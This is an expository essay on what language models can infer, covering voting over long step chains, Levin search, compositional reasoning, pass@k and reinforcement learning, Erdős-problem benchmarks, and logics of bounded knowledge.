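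If the reasoner instead runs the whole chain three times and votes on the final answers, at least two of the three are right only 30% of the time, which is worse than a single run. A majority vote improves accuracy only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong, and after 100 steps an attempt is more likely to be wrong. This may partly explain why majority voting brought Sinha and colleagues only slight improvements, since each of their attempts was a long sum.

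*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a vote on every step to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length. For each move, a program sent the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position. The program repeated the request until one reply was three votes ahead of every other, then used the winning position for the next step. Every move was correct.

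To see why so few votes are enough, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains k more right votes than wrong ones. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1−p)/p)^k. Since this is true of every such sequence, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

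1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

When p is 99%, a lead of three gives about one wrong decision per million, so the model would solve the whole puzzle only about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it would solve the puzzle 99% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was close to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. With a fixed lead, a reasoner that goes on for ever will eventually make a mistake, but it can let the lead grow so that the error probability at step i is at most 0.006/i². These probabilities add up to less than 1% over an infinite chain, so, as in Adams's bound, the chance that the chain never contains an error is more than 99%. With p at 99%, the reasoner needs a lead of two votes at the first step and eight at the millionth. Unreliable steps therefore don't rule out closure over unlimited chains, provided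 that the right answer is always the more likely one and that the votes are independent.

Meyerson and colleagues had good reason to think that both conditions roughly held. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen positions, the model never got the same position wrong in both runs. In the full puzzle, though, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Many of the shared errors came from replies that were unusually long or in the wrong format. The error rate was about 10% for replies longer than 700 tokens, perhaps because the model's reasoning had become confused. The program therefore discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens, and prompted the model again.

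Meyerson and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi to test reliability, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve it. Their system relied on people to supply the strategy and decide what counts as one step, and on a program to carry each result forward. Finding the right steps is a separate difficulty, and they report only preliminary experiments in which models also divide up the problem. The model and the surrounding program completed the chain together, as in the proofs of computational universality.

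### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

Voting lowers accuracy at any step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a lead of three, and under 2% of those that require a lead of ten. One such step can make a whole chain likely to fail while barely changing the average accuracy. If a model is perfect at 254 steps and right 40% of the time at one more, its average accuracy is 99.8%. Someone who assumed that accuracy at every step would predict that independent votes with a lead of three almost always get the whole chain right, when they do so only 23% of the time.

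Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle from *The Illusion of Thinking*. The player must swap two rows of n pieces on a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. As in the million-step experiment, a program prompted the model for one move at a time and the prompt contained the strategy. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time once n reached 12.

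When Pushkin and Abbé added a vote that required a lead of three, o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time for n = 11, 16% for n = 12 and never for n = 13. The newer GPT-5.2 never solved it for n = 15, which takes 255 moves, but solved it 96% of the time for n = 16, which takes 288. A theory in which risk depends only on length cannot explain this. Success depended on whether the chain contained a position that the model misjudged.

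Their remedy is to look ahead. The program first prompts the model for the next move several times. If the replies differ, it prompts the model to continue for eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before, and counts the moves that the continuations make at the disputed point. A wrong move may lead to an obvious problem soon afterwards, which can lead the model to revise it. A continuation that starts one move earlier also reaches the difficult position just after a correct move, where the models did better. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time for n = 13, and GPT-5.2 solved it every time for n = 15.

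The program looks ahead only when the replies differ, so it doesn't catch mistakes the model makes every time. Asking the same model again does not help with such mistakes, as with DeepSeek's repeated misreadings of contracts. A different model might help, because Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested had difficulty with largely different positions.

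## Finding the right chain of steps

In the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping experiments, the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to search for one. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture usually has no such help. Even if the conjecture is in the closure of the axioms, the mathematician still has to find the chain of steps that leads to it.

Suppose a proof takes 10 steps, with 50 options at each step, so there are 50^10, or about 10^17, possible chains. If only one chain works, and a reasoner can't tell whether a chain works until it is complete, choosing steps at random takes about 10^17 attempts on average. A model that picks the right step half the time succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, and one that picks it nine times out of ten succeeds about once in three.

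The expected number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the model has a one-half chance of picking the right step each time, a 100-step proof takes about 10^30 attempts. A model that could recognise each right step immediately would need only about 200 tries at individual steps in total. But checking that a step is valid isn't enough to recognise it as the right one, because a valid step in a proof, like a legal move in the Tower of Hanoi, may still lead nowhere.

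A program can derive everything in a closure as small as the one in the Datalog example, so it doesn't need to search. But the axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many consequences, nearly all of them uninteresting, so a reasoner has to choose which ones to derive.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that solves any problem with a checkable answer almost as fast as the best program for it, in one sense of "almost". The method runs all possible programs but gives the shorter ones more time. In round k, it takes every program of at most k bits, runs a program of length ℓ for 2^(k−ℓ) operations, and checks anything the program outputs. Each additional bit therefore halves the time a program gets. (The programs have to use a code in which none is the beginning of another. The shares of time then add up to at most 1, so round k takes at most 2^k operations.)

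Suppose that program A has ℓ(A) bits and finds a correct answer in T_A operations, including the check. The search succeeds at the latest in the first round k for which 2^(k−ℓ(A)) is at least T_A. All the rounds up to then take fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ(A) × T_A operations. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, omit the small constant and write

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

where x is the problem and U is the universal search. The factor 2^ℓ(A) depends on the length of the program but not on x.

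Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of an RSA public key by multiplying, so Levin's search is already a way to break RSA. Apart from a constant factor, it is as fast as the fastest method that exists, even if nobody has discovered that method. But the constant is too large for the search to be useful. If the fastest program were 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, the constant would be about 10^301.

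### Learning as a way to save time

Achille and Soatto argue that for problems with a checker, the benefit of learning is speed. A reasoner could eventually find the right answer without learning anything. Someone who had never studied mathematics could prove any provable theorem by going through all possible proofs.

Experience helps because it makes useful programs shorter to describe. "Try the factors of the last coefficient" is a complete instruction for someone who has solved many polynomial equations, while a beginner would need a page of explanation. Suppose a problem needs a 100-bit program that runs for one second. Universal search could take 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years. If experience lets the reasoner describe the same program in 20 bits, the search takes about 12 days.

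The speed-up in this example is 2^80, one doubling for each bit saved. Achille and Soatto prove a general version:

log₂(maximum speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the training data, and I(h : D) is roughly the number of bits that having D saves in the shortest description of h. The same relation holds for the ten-step proof. Choosing one of 50 options at random takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits per step, while a step the model picks half the time takes one bit. Over ten steps the model saves about 46 bits, so it is about 2^46, or nearly 10^14, times as fast as random choice.

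Another of their theorems limits the logarithm of the speed-up to the length of the shortest program that describes the process behind the data. If a 30-bit program generated all the training text, learning from any amount of that text could make a solver at most about a billion times as fast. They conclude that learning helps most when the source of the data is complex, although researchers more often assume that simplicity makes learning easier.

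A serious objection to using closure as a measure of ability is that a beginner and an expert who accept the same axioms and rules of inference have the same closure, so the unlimited reasoner models both equally well. Achille and Soatto call a system that solves everything by brute force a "savant". They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation, since a high score alone may only reflect heavy use of either.

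Achille and Soatto's theorems concern the best solver that could exist, and actual training may produce a much worse one. They also assume that a checker is available, which they acknowledge is a narrow case. For example, a program can check a proof, but it can't confirm from the text alone that the street is wet.

### Solving each part but missing the combination

Older tests of whether training teaches models to combine their skills gave discouraging results. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2024) changed mathematics problems so that they no longer had a proper answer. For example, "find the solution of x² + x = 3" became "find the integer solution of x² + x = 3". The solutions involve √13, so no integer works. A separate question tested whether the model knew that √13 is not an integer.

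| | Separate concept | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 70.3% | 36.0% |
| o1-preview, on the web | 92.3% | 87.5% | 67.7% |
| Students | – | 97.6% | 83.8% |

GPT-4 solved 36% of the altered problems. It would have solved about 63% (0.90 × 0.70) if solving them had required only the two pieces of knowledge and its failures on the two had been independent. o1-preview, which wrote out long reasoning before answering, came much closer to the students. But it scored only 38.1% when the researchers used it through OpenAI's API, so the comparison is not very reliable.

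Many of the failures seem to come from not checking whether the problem has a solution. When the prompt warned that it might not, Claude 3 Opus improved from 19% to 41%, and five worked examples raised this to 56%. The students also improved after a warning, to 95%. A model that notices the contradiction only after a warning can infer it in one of the senses that matter for closure, but does not infer it unprompted. Assuming that an exam question has an answer is a reasonable heuristic, since nearly all of them do.

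Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 altered problems together with a large set of ordinary ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, its score on altered problems rose from 6% to 29%, but its score on the originals fell from 41% to 33%, perhaps because it began treating ordinary problems as if they contained traps. It scored only 12% on the altered problems when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge.

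### Reach within a number of attempts

Researchers often measure how far a model can reach by pass@k, the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the ten-step proof with p = 1/1,024, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% for one attempt, 63% for 1,024 attempts and 98% for 4,096. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives a real example in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. The two runs had four solved problems in common, so pass@2 was eight problems, or 17%.

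Lucky guesses inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American maths contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. On a four-option multiple-choice question, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer. Researchers can reduce the problem by checking the reasoning behind correct answers or by using tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing a program that must pass many tests.

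As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for every problem with a nonzero p. A language model normally gives every token, and so every possible proof, a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, even an untrained network would eventually prove every provable theorem. Unlimited pass@k is therefore as uninformative as the weakest sense of "the model can infer R", in which some prompt and some budget would yield R.

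### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reach

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers often then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. The resulting model is much better at mathematics. It might have learned to reach new answers, or it might only have become more likely to give answers that the base model could already reach.

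Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reinforcement-learning models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The reinforcement-learning models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-learning counterpart. In one training run, pass@1 kept rising while pass@256 fell.

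Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 1,000 attempts, while the trained model can solve only A.

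Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had reached correct answers by lucky guesses. They read the responses to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these. The base model had given at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

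The experiment supports a claim about what the models can solve in a few hundred attempts. With only one attempt, reinforcement learning greatly increased what they could solve, and a user without a checker has no way to pick out the one right answer among 128. The experiment is also weak evidence about what the models could solve with unlimited attempts, partly because the researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability at each point. The model could never produce a correct proof that needed a token outside this group.

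Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen solutions that the model finds during training. If the right chain turns up once in 10^17 attempts, the model will never find it and will learn nothing from the problem. This suggests starting with shorter problems. A model that chooses at random among 50 steps solves a two-step problem about once in 2,500 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If it learns from these problems to pick the right step half the time, it will solve a ten-step problem once in 1,024 attempts, so it can then learn from the longer problems too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base version.

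### Training on combined tasks

If premise (3) held for language models, teaching a model two skills separately would be enough for it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on a problem that required both. The models often scored over 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed to combine the two.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using artificial functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a word and another might repeat its last letter, so applying them in turn changes "rain" to "niar" and then "niarr". The model first learned to predict what each function does, and was then trained with reinforcement learning. For this second stage, the researchers prepared 500,000 problems with one function and 500,000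 with two. They also prepared 2,050 test problems with eight functions each.

They found that reinforcement learning on combinations taught the model to compose functions it already knew, including in unseen combinations and longer chains. As *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out, the number of combined tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a model has to learn how to compose. With 25 functions, for example, there are about 150 billion chains of eight, too many for any training set to cover.

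*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. The researchers used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. A model that had first studied worked examples with two parts improved greatly when reinforcement learning continued on chains with three to five parts. A model that had learned the separate skills but had not studied those examples did not improve at all.

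The length of the training problems may explain part of the difference. Yuan and colleagues used chains of two functions, while the shortest chains in *Select and Improve* had three parts. If a model correctly passes a result from one part to the next only one time in ten, it will complete a two-part chain in one attempt in 10 but a five-part chain in only one in 10,000. It may then have too few successes on the longer chains to learn from. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

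Combined training has also worked on more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs, so that a model had to solve the first to get a number it needed for the second. It then tested models on chains of three. The table gives the average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
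| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

The shape of a combination matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and expressions of shapes they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones. Even at the same depth, they remained unreliable on expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b × (c − d)). One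 possible reason is that a model writing from left to right must choose a before it has worked out what to subtract from it.

Together, the experiments suggest that composing is a separate skill, which a model can learn from short combinations and extend to somewhat longer ones. So (3) is closer to true of a model after the right training, but none of the experiments shows that the skill extends to chains of every length.

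### Sixty-eight open problems

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, so open problems are a good test of what it can find by searching. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* that a database of AI attempts at these problems showed success rates of one to two per cent, mostly on easier ones. People rarely publish failures, so readers of the published results could easily have expected a much higher rate.

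*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a controlled test of five models on 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom selected conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

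Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
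| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller than that of {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra's proof shows that no such fraction exists.

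A conjecture may have several proofs, which makes one easier to find. The six disproofs of problem 74 appear to use three different arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126. So the assumption that only one chain works was too pessimistic for these problems.

### Reach as a function of budget

Every correct Lean proof is a chain of steps from Lean's axioms. Levin's search, or simply listing all possible proofs, would therefore eventually settle all 68 conjectures, except any that are independent of the axioms and so have neither a proof nor a disproof. An unlimited reasoner would score close to 100% on a test where Astra scored 3%. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI called AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon".

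A larger budget clearly helped. Four of the successes cost more than $300, and two of the conjectures yielded in only one of three attempts. But most of the additional money paid for failures. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost about $44,000 per solved conjecture. (Part of this paid for solving the same conjectures again.)

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, Adamczewski and Bloom tried 56 between two and five times, making 172 attempts in total. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would have been 97%. But if the chance had been one in 1,000, the probability of no successes would have been 84%, and a solution would cost about $300,000 on average at $300 per attempt. The failures therefore suggest that these conjectures were too expensive for Astra at that budget, but they cannot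 show that the conjectures lie outside the closure.

By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least 12 of those were problems that Astra had failed to solve. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI in October. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that OpenAI had given the unreleased model that produced the results about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

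*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the full cost per result was about eleven times higher. OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of all the problems it had posed. Only 42% of the results came with a full proof in Lean, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others could replicate them.

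If the claims hold up, they fit the account of learning as a way to save time. The axioms of mathematics and their closure did not change between August and October, but a better model took only a few hours to find chains of steps that earlier models had missed. It is therefore risky to use a model's failures today to forecast which conjectures it will reach next year.

The results are weaker evidence about questions that have no checker. Astra could take many wrong turns because Lean would reject a faulty proof. When someone asks a language model whether the street is slippery, more attempts will produce more yes and no answers, but the model still has to choose between them.

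## Formal models of reasoners with limited computation

If a reasoner doesn't infer everything in the closure, a theory of what it knows needs to replace the closure with something else. Logicians have proposed replacements since the 1960s, and computer scientists have since added several quantitative ones. A useful test case for all of them is a language model that has learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but can give the birthplace of Russ's spouse only if it first writes "Hay". A good formal model of limited reasoning should allow this failure and explain why it helps the language model to write down something it had already learned.

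### How possible worlds make an agent omniscient

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a logic of knowledge based on possible worlds, in which an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Halpern and Pucella give the modern form of this definition in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*.

The statements "it is raining" (P), "the street is wet" (Q) and "the street is slippery" (R) can be true or false in eight combinations, so an agent who doesn't know which are true considers eight worlds possible. Learning P removes the four in which it isn't raining. Learning P→Q removes the two remaining worlds in which the street is dry. Learning Q→R removes the world in which the street is wet but not slippery, and R is true in the only world left. The agent therefore knows R, although it never took a step of inference.

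The same holds for any premises. If a conclusion follows from what the agent knows, it is true in every world where the premises are all true. These worlds include every world the agent considers possible, so the agent knows the conclusion. It also knows every tautology. This property, called logical omniscience, follows from the definition, which does not represent computation that takes time or fails. The agent in the test case therefore knows where Russ's spouse was born as soon as it knows the two facts.

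Assuming omniscience does no harm in some applications, but Halpern and Pucella list others where it does. For instance, an omniscient attacker could break RSA, and game theorists may want to know what players do when an equilibrium is hard to compute. Omniscience also leaves philosophers nothing to learn by reasoning. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes the problem as finding an account of knowledge on which people can learn new things by thinking alone.

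### Agents that know less

The easiest remedy is to list the statements the agent knows and not require the list to be closed under anything. Aaronson calls this vacuous, since it doesn't help explain how or why anybody knows the things on the list.

Hector Levesque's 1984 logic separates explicit from implicit belief. It replaces worlds with situations, where a statement can be true, false, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation it considers, and implicitly believes whatever follows from those beliefs by ordinary logic. Explicit belief is not closed under modus ponens, because P and P→Q (read as "not P, or Q") can both be true in a situation where Q is not. This happens when P is both true and false, since P→Q is true whenever P is false.

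This has a computational advantage. For statements in a suitable standard form, a program can check in polynomial time whether explicitly believing one implies explicitly believing another, while nobody knows a method that fast for ordinary consequence. But an agent who explicitly believes P still explicitly believes "P or S" for every S. The explanation of the failure is also odd, because the agent misses Q by taking seriously a situation in which it both is and isn't raining, not by running out of time. In the test case, writing "Hay" would make no difference, since the agent already explicitly believed that Russ is married to Hay.

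Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic of 1988 keeps ordinary worlds but also requires an agent to be aware of a statement in order to know it. A separate list specifies which statements the agent is aware of. An agent that is aware of everything in the rain example except R knows the premises and Q, but does not know R. Another approach, from 1982, lets the agent consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail and even a tautology can be false.

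These approaches can fit any failure, which is also their weakness. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite list of statements, each approach can describe an agent who knows exactly those. For the awareness approach, the proof uses an agent who considers no world possible. Every statement is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers, so it knows whatever is on its awareness list. A theorist could describe the test case by adding "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" to that list when the language model writes "Hay", but this would not explain what happened.

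Halpern and Pucella then show that the approaches differ if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible, as it must when probabilities are involved. An agent in awareness logic then cannot know two contradictory statements, because no ordinary world makes both true, whereas a plain list still allows this. The difference matters for a language model that has learned two birth years for the same composer.

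### Knowledge as the output of an algorithm

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994 that an agent knows a statement if its knowledge algorithm answers "yes" when given that statement. The algorithm may also answer "no" or "?". Suppose it applies one round of modus ponens to the premises about rain and answers "?" if it hasn't derived the statement. The agent then knows Q but not R, because the algorithm stopped after one round.

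In the original version, the algorithm also receives the agent's local state, roughly the information the agent has at that moment. The test case requires this input. We can treat a forward pass as the algorithm and the text so far as the local state. The algorithm finds the city when the text contains "Hay" as well as the question, but not when it contains only the question. Writing the name changes the local state, even though it adds no new fact about the world.

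The fit is imperfect because a language model often names a wrong city where the algorithm should return "?". To be sound, a knowledge algorithm must answer "yes" only to statements that the agent knows in Hintikka's sense, and a model that guesses fails this condition. The framework also allows any algorithm, so it yields predictions only when we know something about the particular algorithm, such as how many lookups fit into one pass.

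Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis's step logic, developed around 1990, includes time in the logic. An agent that has P and P→Q at time i has Q at time i + 1. In the rain example, Q arrives at time 1 and R at time 2, as in the rounds that build up a closure. But the agent also has a clock and can inspect its own beliefs, so at time 1 it can notice that it does not yet believe R. In one of their examples, a man reasons that he would know if he had a brother, finds no such belief among his present ones, and concludes that he has no brother. When the agent notices a contradiction, it stops carrying the two contradictory statements forward, so its set of beliefs can shrink as well as grow.

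If each forward pass is one unit of time, step logic gives the right order of events in the test case, with "Hay" at time 1 and "Showing" at time 2. Step logic does not explain why the first result has to be written down, because its agent normally keeps its conclusions. The agent also draws every conclusion available at each moment, so the number of beliefs can grow very quickly. If the agent never discards anything, it eventually reaches any given statement in the closure.

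*On Games and Computation* (Kuusisto, 2019) suggests stricter limits. The agent may use its inference rules only a fixed number of times, and it can hold only a limited number of statements at once, so it may have to discard some as it reasons. A limit on memory can make a conclusion unreachable however much time the agent has. Suppose an agent can hold three statements and starts with P, P→Q and Q→R. When it derives Q, it must discard one of the four. If it discards Q→R, it can never derive R. If it discards Q, it is back where it started. If it discards P or P→Q, it can still derive R. An agent that chooses at random each time reaches R with probability two thirds.

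Kuusisto's agent may also believe both a statement and its negation without noticing. If it stores its beliefs in two large tables, one for what it thinks is true and one for what it thinks is false, finding a contradiction between them takes computation.

### Knowing how to answer in a reasonable time

Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people, asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, can work out that it is, perhaps by noticing that (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Asked for the prime factors of 1591, they probably can't answer. Yet both answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether these people know the prime factors. The speed of someone's answer also doesn't show whether they have seen the fact before. A reader has probably seen before that 91 is composite but may need a while to recall it, and will see at once that 83,190 is composite without ever having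 thought about that number.

Aaronson concludes that only a small part of knowledge concerns the truth of single statements. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having an algorithm that answers a large family of questions, and Aaronson suggests requiring it to do so in a reasonable time. But this account could still lead to omniscience. If someone who can compute f and g efficiently can also compute g∘f efficiently, and so on, the closure of a few simple skills under composition might include every computation.

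A class of functions can be closed under composition without allowing unlimited computation, as Alan Cobham showed in 1965. He gave a set of axioms for "efficiently computable" and proved that the functions they generate are exactly those that run in polynomial time. The axioms start from simple functions such as addition and multiplication and allow unrestricted composition, but they restrict repetition. A function may be repeated only if its output is never longer than its input, and repetition controlled by a number k runs about log₂ k times instead of k times. The function runs nine times when k is 1,000 and 19 times when k is a million.

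Another basic function turns an n-bit number into 2^(n²), which allows n² repetitions. Applying it twice allows about n⁴ repetitions, and three times about n⁸, but no fixed number of applications allows 2^n. A class of abilities can thus be closed under composition without including everything computable. The class stays small because the length of a chain can grow only so fast with the input.

This solves the logical problem but gives the wrong answer in the test case. It implies that if looking up a person's spouse and looking up a person's birthplace are both easy, then looking up the spouse's birthplace is easy too. Cobham's axioms classify functions by whether an efficient program for them exists, but the language model has not acquired the program for the combined lookup in a form it can run in one pass. A class of functions that is not closed under composition would describe the model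 better. For example, if two functions each need a network of 32 layers, running one after the other may need 64.

### Closure to a limited depth

The simplest numerical model stops building the closure early, after d rounds. The set cl_d(K) contains the statements a reasoner holds after d rounds, starting from K. In this example, K contains S0 and the eight conditionals S0→S1, S1→S2, and so on up to S7→S8. The table compares a reasoner that uses only modus ponens with one that can also combine two conditionals, such as S0→S1 and S1→S2, into S0→S2.

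| Rounds | Furthest, modus ponens only | Statements held | Furthest, with joining | Statements held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0 | 9 | S0 | 9 |
| 1 | S1 | 10 | S1 | 17 |
| 2 | S2 | 11 | S3 | 30 |
| 3 | S3 | 12 | S7 | 44 |
| 4 | S4 | 13 | S8 | 45 |
| 8 | S8 | 17 | S8 | 45 |

The second reasoner finishes in half the rounds but must store many more statements. Depth limits and closure both mean little until we know which steps they apply to.

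Closure to depth d obeys two of Tarski's three laws. It contains the start, and it never shrinks when the start grows. But it breaks the third, because taking it twice does add something:

cl_d(cl_d(K)) = cl_2d(K)

This explains why writing out intermediate results helps a language model that can do only one lookup per pass. It reaches "Hay" in the first pass and "Showing" in the next. If closure to depth d were a closure operator, the model could never infer more by going over its own output.

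However, a single value of d is too simple to describe real networks. Zhang and colleagues' eight-layer network learned to join some pairs of facts in one pass but never learned to join others, even though every pair needed two lookups.

Xu shows how a receiver's inference depth affects the cost of communication. In this theory, a sender picks statements at random from a finite knowledge base and describes each one to a receiver. A description is good enough if the receiver can recover the whole knowledge base from it and the other statements within δ rounds. If the others already yield the statement in that time, any description will do. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that no single description can replace two different indispensable statements, the average number of bits needed is

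R(δ) = P_δ × H(π_δ)

Here P_δ is the probability of picking an indispensable statement, and H(π_δ) is the average number of bits needed to identify it.

In Xu's example, the knowledge base holds a, b, d and e, all equally likely. Rules lead from a to c to d and from b to f to e, but c and f are not in the base. A receiver with a depth of 0 or 1 cannot derive d or e, so the sender has to distinguish all four statements, which takes 2 bits. At depth 2, the receiver can derive d and e. Half the time the sender picks one of these and needs no bits, and the other half it needs one bit to distinguish a from b, so the average falls to half a bit.

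A second version of the theory in *Semantic Rate–Distortion Theory* (Xu, 2026) lets the receiver vary its depth from one statement to the next, so we can calculate how many bits each round of inference saves. If the receiver uses depth 2 for half of the statements and depth 0 for the rest, its average depth is 1 and it needs 1.25 bits on average. Each round of inference therefore saves 0.75 bits.

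The theorem concerns bits sent to a receiver that already has the rest of the knowledge base, not space in a network's parameters. There may well be a similar trade-off between storage and inference in language models, since a model that can chain two steps has less need to store d.

### Information that only computation makes usable

In Shannon's theory of information, if X is evidence about an unknown quantity Y, no deterministic computation on X can yield more information about Y than X already carries. This is the data-processing inequality. For anyone who knows both facts, the question about Russ determines the answer, so working out "Hay" adds no information.

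Yilun Xu, Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information in 2020 that does register a difference. It depends on a family V of predictors that the observer can use:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The surprise at an outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the predictor assigned to that outcome. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure equals Shannon's.

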